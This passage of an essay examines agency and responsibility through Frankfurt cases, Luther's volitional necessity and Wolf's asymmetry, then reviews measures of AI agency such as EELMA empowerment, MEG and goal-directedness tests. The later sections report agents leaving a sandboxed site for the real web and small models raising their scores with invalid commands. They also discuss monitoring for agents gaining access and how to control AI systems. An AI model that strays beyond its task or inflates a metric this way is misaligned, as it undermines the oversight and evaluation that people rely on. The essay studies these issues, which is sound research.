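The argument depends mostly on step 4. Jones's reasons explain what he did, and removing Black would change neither the reasons nor the action. If this is right, responsibility depends on why someone acted, which is a separate question from how many options they had.

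### Does some alternative always remain?

The main objection is that Black cannot remove every alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that Black needs some sign beforehand that Jones is going to decide differently, and Jones could have shown that sign. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls this remaining alternative a mere "flicker" of freedom. If the sign is an involuntary blush, it is not an action, so it is hard to see how the power to blush could make Jones responsible for anything.

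Vihvelin's *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* develops the objection by separating two kinds of intervener. A conditional intervener reacts when Jones begins to choose or do the wrong thing. The locked door is this kind of intervener in John Locke's example of a prisoner who wakes in a locked room and is happy to stay. The door would stop him if he tried to leave, but he can still try. A counterfactual intervener, like Black in Frankfurt's original story, reacts to some earlier sign and acts before Jones has begun to choose.

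Vihvelin argues that a counterfactual intervener who does nothing leaves a person's ability to choose otherwise intact. Suppose Black can predict each morning how a fair coin will land that evening. Black fixes the coin to land heads whenever the prediction is tails, and otherwise does nothing. The coin then lands heads every night. But on the nights when Black does nothing, the coin still has an even chance of landing tails, and anyone who bet on tails lost fairly. The coin never will land tails, but it doesn't follow that it never can, and Vihvelin says the same of Jones's choices.

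The difference between the two kinds of intervener also affects the maze agent's potential empowerment. Suppose the sign points right and an engineer installs a device to ensure the agent gets the cheese. One version watches for a warning signal in the agent's program that always comes before a wrong choice. When a researcher calculates potential empowerment, a random source chooses the actions and gives no such signal, so the device stays off and all three outcomes remain possible. Another version waits until the agent starts to make a wrong move and then steers it to the cheese, so every action has the same result.

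| Device | Potential empowerment | Actual empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| Reacts to an earlier warning signal | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| Reacts to the start of a wrong move | 0 | 0 |

The agent reads the sign and goes to the cheese in all three cases, and neither device ever has to act. If it is an agent in the first case, it is hard to deny that it is one in the last. Zero potential empowerment therefore does not prove that agency is absent. Even if an experimenter forced a wrong move, the outcome would stay the same. The experimenter would have to switch off the device to see how the agent's own move affects the outcome.

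The flicker has a counterpart here. If the agent could feel the device take over, it would have two distinguishable outcomes, cheese with a jolt and cheese without one, and its potential empowerment would be 1 bit. But this difference in outcomes has little to do with why the agent went to the cheese.

Vihvelin's argument is a good defence of the claim that Jones had an alternative in Frankfurt's original case. It is less clear that this alternative makes him responsible. Whittle imagines that Black leaves a device in Jones's brain for life, programmed with every decision Black wants, and that by an amazing coincidence Jones always makes those decisions unaided. Whittle argues that, on Fara's account, Jones would lack even the global ability to do otherwise, but that we would still be inclined to hold him responsible. The case is so strange that intuitions about it deserve limited weight,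 but it suggests that we should consider the source of Jones's decisions before considering how many options he had.

### When the preference itself rules out the alternative

Frankfurt's case does not settle the question about strong preferences, because Black never intervenes, whereas the maze agent's preference for cheese both rules out the other moves and produces the move it makes. Someone could accept that an agent remains responsible when its alternatives are blocked by something that plays no part in its action, and still think that a preference like this rules out responsibility. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) similarly argues that a person can agree with Frankfurt about alternatives and still believe that determinism rules out responsibility.

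Chisholm argued that if a flood of desire causes a weak-willed man to give in, the man is no more responsible than a badly built dam that breaks under a flood of water. He applied the same reasoning to good people. An ancient author praised the Roman statesman Cato for being good "because he could not be otherwise". Chisholm agreed with the philosopher Thomas Reid that this, taken literally, praises Cato's constitution and not Cato, who deserves credit only if he had the power to do wrong and did not use it.

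In 1969, Frankfurt responded by revising the principle. Under his version, a person is not responsible if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Someone who cannot avoid an action may well be responsible if they also do it because they really want to, even if the causes of that inability help to produce the action. A strong preference therefore need not be an excuse, since acting on it can be doing what one really wants.

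Frankfurt later gave the name "volitional necessity" to one way that caring about something can limit what a person is able to do. The best-known example is Martin Luther, who is said to have refused to take back his writings with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other." *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, a commentary on addiction, explains that the impossibility was neither logical nor causal, and that Luther knew he could in one sense take them back. He was physically able to say the words of a retraction, but he cared about something too much to say them.

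Frankfurt also described a mother who is tempted to abandon her child and finds that she cannot. She is stopped by the way she cares about the child and about herself as its mother. She need not be thinking of her duty, and she may not believe that every mother would find it impossible to abandon her child. According to *Book Review: The Importance of What We Care About*, Frankfurt's point is that people in this position do not typically feel that something has overcome their will, because the compulsion is compatible with it.

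Dennett drew a similar lesson from Luther, who was plainly taking responsibility when he said "I can do no other." If having no alternative were always an excuse, he would have been avoiding responsibility by saying this. A conviction that leaves only one acceptable option can make an action more fully someone's own.

Frankfurt also argued that people need such limits, because without them our decisions would be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this and argues that people can form the cares that guide their lives while remaining free to form different ones. This section needs only the weaker claim that such limits are compatible with agency. Even if nobody needs volitional necessity to be an agent, it does not follow that Luther stopped being one.

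### Being unable to act against good reasons

Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, replies differently to Chisholm's view of Cato. Wolf argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free and responsible even if they could not have done otherwise, while someone who does the wrong thing is responsible only if they could have. *Freedom and Reason* reports that the question behind this asymmetry is why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than the good and the true.

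An agent's actual empowerment can plausibly rise without any gain in agency. Suppose a bookkeeper who has checked a column of figures cannot bring herself to write down the wrong total. If she started writing a random number now and then, her choices would have more entropy and her actual empowerment would rise. But she would not have gained anything worth calling agency, because being able to ignore what she knows does not help her keep accounts.

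A defender of Chisholm might say that someone who writes the correct total also has the power to write a wrong one, and sensibly never uses it. She is physically able to write it. But if the power must also include being able to choose a wrong total while seeing no reason to, it is a power to be irrational. Mayr defends a restricted form of the asymmetry between praise and blame, arguing that responsibility for praiseworthy actions cannot generally depend on having been able to act otherwise.

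Wolf's view works better for praise than for agency in general because it requires good reasons. The burglar has no good reasons, but still responds to reasons when waiting for the owners to leave. If we drop the requirement that the reasons be good, the remaining condition is that an agent's choice should depend on what the agent takes to count for or against it. Both the burglar and the bookkeeper can meet that condition while having only one acceptable option at each step.

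### Compulsion and conviction

Some strong desires do seem to reduce agency. Frankfurt's standard example is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, and takes the drug anyway. Scanlon says this addict is not morally responsible for taking the drug and suffers from a kind of internal unfreedom. Frankfurt's revised principle also implies that the addict is not responsible, since the addict takes the drug only because the craving is irresistible.

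The addict and Luther can have identical scores. Suppose each faces three options with three distinct results, and has the same utilities as the maze agent at the cue and a preference strength of 5. Both get the maze agent's scores, 0.06 bits of actual empowerment and 1.585 bits of potential empowerment. Increasing the preference strength would lower their actual empowerment by the same amount, although it would mean a firmer conviction for Luther and a worse craving for the addict.

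One difference is that Luther endorsed the conviction that moved him, while the unwilling addict wishes the craving would go away. But endorsement alone is not enough for agency. A willing addict might endorse a craving that no argument or danger could change. People may also come to endorse preferences that result from oppression, as the literature on adaptive preferences shows.

Luther and the addict in the philosophical example also differ in whether their choices would change if their reasons did. Luther said that he would recant if Scripture or plain reason convinced him he was wrong, while the addict would take the drug whatever anyone showed them. Many real people with addictions do respond to some incentives, which is a reason to treat responsiveness as a matter of degree.

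Whether a person can resist temptation can also depend on how it arrives. Chisholm described an official who would never ask for a bribe but could not bring himself to refuse $10,000 that someone was already leaving behind his garage. He can act on his scruples in the first situation but not in the second, so a single measure of how much he wants money would not predict when he loses control.

| Case | Does the agent endorse the preference? | Would the choice change with reasons? |
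|---|---|---|
| Luther | Yes | Yes, if he were convinced he was wrong |
| Unwilling addict | No | No |
| Willing addict | Yes | No |
| Cheese-loving maze agent | It has no attitude to its preference | Yes, if the sign pointed the other way |
| Robot that always shoots | It has no attitude to its preference | No |

The maze agent's choice depends on reasons about how to get cheese, but no reason could change its aim of getting cheese. Luther could have revised his aim as well as his means. If agency requires the ability to reflect on one's aims, Luther therefore ranks well above the maze agent, but if it requires only that beliefs and desires guide action, both count as agents.

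Plasticity, the flow of information from observations to actions, detects some of this difference, since the maze agent has some and the robot has none. But an addict who reaches for a drink only when they see a bottle also has plasticity. To tell this reaction from a response to reasons, a researcher would have to change what the addict believes about the drink, for instance by showing them that it is poisoned, and see whether the addict still reaches for it.

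## Measuring and classifying AI systems

AI systems are easier to test than people, because a researcher can run the same system hundreds of times and change its instructions or surroundings between runs. Developers mostly use benchmarks, which score a system on a fixed set of tasks. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) point out that benchmarks take a lot of work to build and can miss what a system does outside the chosen tasks. They propose empowerment as an additional measure, because calculating it requires no goals or rewards.

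EELMA is a method for studying language-model agents, programs in which a language model such as GPT-4o reads a description of the current situation and writes the next action. The method first appeared in 2025, and the paper describing it has since been revised and extended.

### Estimating empowerment from text

EELMA estimates a form of actual empowerment:

E(π) = average over visited states s of I(A; S* | s),

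where A follows the agent's own policy π, and S* is the state a random number of steps later, with near times more likely than distant ones.

In a small maze, a researcher can estimate this by counting how often each action leads to each state. Counting breaks down with text, because many different sentences can describe the same state. EELMA instead works as follows:

1. Record many runs, and from each take an observation, the action that followed it and a later observation.
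2. Use a small language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar numbers.
3. Train a scoring function to pick out the true later observation from observations in other runs, given only the current observation.
4. Train it to do the same given both the current observation and the action.
5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the result over all the records.

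The difference approximates the logarithm of the factor by which the action multiplied the probability of the later observation. Suppose half of all visits to an online shop end at the checkout, but all visits in which the agent clicks "buy" end there. The click doubles the probability of reaching the checkout, so it contributes 1 bit. The scoring errors don't always cancel, so an estimate of mutual information can be negative, although the true value is always at least zero.

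### Tests on games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games small enough to calculate empowerment directly. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes, some of which it could push. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, moving four disks between three rods without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 is a perfect match). EELMA also did better than counting when the researchers reworded the descriptions at random. Its typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting. However, the paper's appendix reports an average estimate of 0.025 bits for the reworded puzzle against a true value of 0.295, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.13. The method therefore seems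 reliable for simple descriptions but doubtful for complicated ones.

Asking a language model for the score directly worked much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the definition of empowerment and a summary of what had happened in each state, but its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high.

The researchers then varied the agents and compared their scores with their average reward, which was lower when an agent took longer to finish. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The score rose when agents could remember more of their previous steps. Across these changes and a range of models, agents with higher scores generally earned more reward.

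### Tests on websites and customer service

The relationship between empowerment and reward was less consistent in more realistic tasks. WebArena is a set of copies of real websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of its sites. On three of them, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but four models provide only limited evidence. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. The correlation in the pooled results was only 0.39.

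The choice of reward also affects how models rank. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, but GPT-4o had higher empowerment, at 0.71 bits compared with 0.39. The reward was reduced for delay, and GPT-4o earned more because it needed fewer steps when it succeeded.

Two other results show how an agent can score high without being good at its task. Qwen left the copy of Reddit in about 40% of its runs, often for the real site, and visiting so many irrelevant pages raised its score. In a customer-service test with very low success rates, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented varied invalid commands and received varied error messages. These agents did influence what they observed, like the person flipping useless switches.

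Song and colleagues suggest using the score to find important moments within a run. In their test, agents had to log in to a shop's administration page with a username and password from another page. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. People could therefore watch for unusually high scores as a sign that an agent is about to gain new access, although the negative average shows that individual scores are imprecise.

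All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how much influence today's agents have.

### Larger simulated worlds

Newer work has moved from small grids to larger worlds, though not with language models. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek states with high potential empowerment. The program learns a varied set of skills and scores each state by estimating how many distinguishable results those skills can produce from it. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear.

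The estimate is a lower limit on potential empowerment because the agent may not have learned every useful skill. In practice, measuring it therefore depends partly on which skills the agent has learned.

Ji and colleagues also had to decide which outcomes to count, and in Crafter they counted only the contents of the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have raised its score by learning skills that made it ill or hungry.

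### Two explanations for a low score

Song and colleagues compared the agents' scores with the channel capacity of each game. As the number of boxes rose from four to seven, or the number of disks from three to five, the agents used a smaller share of the available capacity. Their rewards fell too, so the researchers concluded that the agents were struggling with the harder games.

That conclusion depends on the rewards. Without them, the gap between capacity and measured influence could mean either that an agent is unable to use its options or that it always chooses the one it prefers. For example, the maze agent at the cue has the largest possible gap, 1.585 bits, but never makes a mistake.

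Song and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a new goal at random for each run. In the grid game, the agent's initial instructions specified the goal, but later observations listed only the positions of the agent and the boxes. Because the goal changed between runs, the agent's moves varied even from the same position.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of an empty grid and can move in four directions. We count the results of its next move in runs where the goal is always directly above it, and compare them with runs where the goal is equally likely to be in any direction. Goal revelation is the information the agent's move gives about its goal.

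| Agent | Actual empowerment, same goal every time | Actual empowerment, random goals | Goal revelation, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the goal | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always moves up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

Potential empowerment is 2 bits in every case. With one fixed goal, the capable agent scores the same as an agent that can only move up. Varying the goal distinguishes these two agents, but a researcher also needs goal revelation or the success rate to distinguish the capable agent from the random one. If the researcher included the goal in the description of the state, the capable agent's score would be zero even with random goals, because its move would be predictable from the state.

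A mathematical result that Song and colleagues use to justify their measure has the same limitation. It guarantees a minimum reward on average over many possible goals, so the guarantee does not apply to an agent with one fixed goal.

Varying the instructions may not be enough to explain an agent's behavior. An agent that always moves up, whatever it is told, may not understand the instructions, or it may understand them and prefer something at the top of the grid. Moving that object would help distinguish these cases, since an agent that wanted it should change direction.

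*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes, it picked up the useless key in 67% of runs. Its errors were therefore not all random, but these results don't show whether the agent wanted the key or had mistaken it for something it needed.

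### Measuring goal-directedness instead

Other researchers assume that an agent has a goal and ask how well this explains its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

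To calculate MEG, a researcher chooses a utility function and finds the most random policy that achieves each possible level of average utility. For a single decision these are softmax policies. The researcher then selects the one that best predicts the agent's actions, and compares its predictions with guessing evenly among the N possible actions:

MEG = max over b of the average of [ log2 p_b(a | s) − log2(1/N) ],

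where p_b is the softmax policy with preference strength b. Because the method adjusts b to fit the behaviour, doubling every utility makes no difference.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, MEG is 1 bit, because a utility function that favours cheese predicts every move. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.28 bits, and if it moves at random, MEG is zero.

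At the cue in the maze, this gives almost the opposite results from actual empowerment. These are the scores for the softmax agents with utilities of 1 for cheese, 0 for the sign and −1 for the shock.

| Preference strength, b | Actual empowerment | MEG for those utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 1.20 bits | 0.38 bits |
| 3 | 0.30 bits | 1.29 bits |
| No errors | 0 | 1.585 bits |

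The two scores add up to 1.585 bits in every row. When each action leads to a different outcome, actual empowerment is the randomness that remains in the agent's choice, and MEG is how much the agent's preferences have reduced that randomness. MEG therefore ranks the cheese-seeker above the machine that rolls a die.

MEG is also zero for a utility function that the agent's actions can't affect. Once the agent is trapped in an arm, all its moves lead to the same observation, so a preference for cheese doesn't predict which move it will make. MEG can therefore distinguish the trapped agent from the agent at the cue, although both have zero actual empowerment.

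A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, has zero MEG for cheese, because it finds the cheese no more often than a mouse that moves at random. But its MEG for being on the right-hand side is 1 bit, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the researcher allows any utility function over them. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

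A high MEG can also mean that an agent is avoiding the goal. An agent that reliably avoids cheese scores the same as one that reliably seeks it, since the formula allows b to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign when an agent does worse than chance. MEG also falls when a goal becomes easier to achieve. When the researchers enlarged the goal area in a simulated world with a cliff, the score of an agent that acted perfectly went down, because doing well had become weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal.

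*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The right-going mouse supports part of this claim, since its score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. But two researchers who choose the same outcomes and circumstances will calculate the same MEG. Its results therefore aren't arbitrary, even though they depend on these choices, as empowerment depends on the choice of sensors and horizon.

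### Separating ability from effort

MEG can be low because an agent isn't pursuing a goal or because it isn't good enough at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability. They compare an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its skills:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with its skills − random performance).

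In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. The researchers test separately how accurately the model can estimate a block's height, and calculate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that accurately. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's skills would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skills allow.

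Most of the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their skills. When they had to estimate heights as part of a larger task, they often took too few measurements. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. The tested models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that a model can have a skill and fail to use it.

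The measure gives sensible results in the maze. After reading the sign, the agent that always gets cheese has a GD of 1 for getting cheese. If a researcher told it to find the shock and it went to the cheese anyway, its GD for the shock would be −1, because it would be doing worse than chance at a task it could easily do. This would suggest a conflicting preference, whereas a score near zero could also come from a lack of effort.

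However, the calculation assumes that the researcher has identified the relevant skills. Everitt and colleagues do this by dividing a task into smaller ones, but a model might be able to do each smaller task and still be unable to combine them. The researchers would then mistake this inability for a lack of effort.

Looking inside a model can provide further evidence. Arghal and colleagues trained simple programs to read GPT-OSS-20B's beliefs from its internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted this map. If an agent goes the wrong way because its map misplaces the goal, the move makes sense given its beliefs, but a score based only on the true grid would count it as a failure to pursue the goal.

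### Defining agency by beliefs and desires

Wilson and colleagues, whose definition of agency includes beliefs and desires, think that AI researchers have relied too heavily on autonomy and goal-directedness. The levels used to classify self-driving cars, for example, rank systems by how much they can do without a person. But a robot's autonomy can vary with its surroundings and with the task. It might need no help in an orderly factory but a lot in a crowded street, or it might navigate by itself while people choose its destination.

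The paper's own three criteria are intentionality (the system acts on its beliefs and desires), rationality (its decisions follow from its understanding of the world) and explainability (an observer can explain its actions as effects of its intentionality and rationality).

Someone who turns on the kitchen light because they want to eat and believe the fridge is in there meets all three conditions. According to Wilson and colleagues, an active inference agent does too. Its probabilities for the state of the world act as beliefs, and its prior over observations acts as desires. An observer can inspect how it combines them to choose a policy.

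Potential empowerment fits these criteria poorly. It ignores what the agent wants and how it chooses, so the score would stay the same if the agent started choosing actions that made no sense given its desires. The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain those actions. A neural network that nobody understands has the same objective empowerment as a transparent program with the same effects on the world.

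The mismatch is clearest when we follow one agent through the maze. Wilson and colleagues say that an active inference agent is always rational relative to its own model, because any strange behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions. The cheese-loving agent therefore meets their definition at every stage, but its score rises from 1 bit to 1.585 bits and then falls to zero. The score must therefore measure how many outcomes the agent can bring about from where it is, rather than the three criteria.

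They could reply that an agent with little control has little opportunity to act on its desires. After reading the sign, the agent can match its actions to its preferences, which it couldn't do before. This is a good reason to measure empowerment alongside agency. But they also describe an agent that prefers to see the same observation repeatedly and so goes straight into an arm. That agent gets what it wants, for reasons an observer can explain, but still gets the score they associate with low agency.

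MEG is closer to their definition, because it gives higher scores to behaviour that a desire explains. But it doesn't require the system to have internal beliefs or desires, so a simple device that behaves the same way gets the same score. Researchers could use the methods of Arghal and colleagues to check whether a model's internal beliefs match the explanation.

### Which controls would work

Wilson and colleagues use their scores to recommend ways of controlling AI systems. They say zero-agency systems respond only to external controls such as physical constraints, while systems with intermediate agency also respond to attempts to shape their preferences. Controlling high-agency systems requires engaging their own model of the world, through social or moral influence or changes to their preferences. They write that governance "must shift from external control to internal modulation" as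 empowerment increases.

Classifying AI systems by their actual empowerment, which has been considered as an alternative measure of agency, would go badly wrong. The cheese-loving agent always scores zero, so it would belong to the class that only physical constraints can influence. But changing its preferences would completely change what it did. If someone reversed them after it had read the sign, it would go to the shock.

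Wilson and colleagues base their classes on potential empowerment, which avoids this mistake but leads to others. The table shows whether each kind of control would affect what the system observes next.

| System | Potential empowerment | Would new preferences help to control it? | Would closing an arm help to control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-loving agent at the cue | 1.585 bits | Yes | Yes |
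| Die-rolling machine at the cue | 1.585 bits | No, because it doesn't act on preferences | Yes |
| Cheese-loving agent in an arm | 0 | No, because every move has the same result | No, because it is already trapped |

The die-rolling machine belongs to the high-agency class, but it has no preferences to influence. External control, however, still works on a system with the highest score. A wall would stop both the machine and the cheese-loving agent. If an engineer closed the arm containing the cheese, so that an agent trying to enter it stayed at the cue, the agent would get no cheese and its potential empowerment would fall to 1 bit.

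The claim is most plausible for the trapped agent, since changing its preferences would not change what it observes. But the control that would help is opening the arm, which removes a constraint. The agent was also in the high-agency class one move earlier. A regulator who classified the system by its score at a single moment would have to reclassify it at every step, even though its program had not changed.

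One argument for the general trend is that a system with more options can find more ways around any one obstacle. Physical constraints might then require more resources or become less reliable, which would make it more important to influence the system's preferences. The constraints wouldn't necessarily stop working, and Wilson and colleagues' experiment doesn't test any controls.

A direct test would change a system's preferences in some runs and its surroundings in others, then compare the effects on its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues took a small step towards this with motivational prompts, which had only a modest effect on models that could take many different actions. A system with many options is therefore not necessarily easy to influence by telling it what to care about. Retraining might have a larger effect than prompting, but this couldn't be predicted from the number of options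 either.
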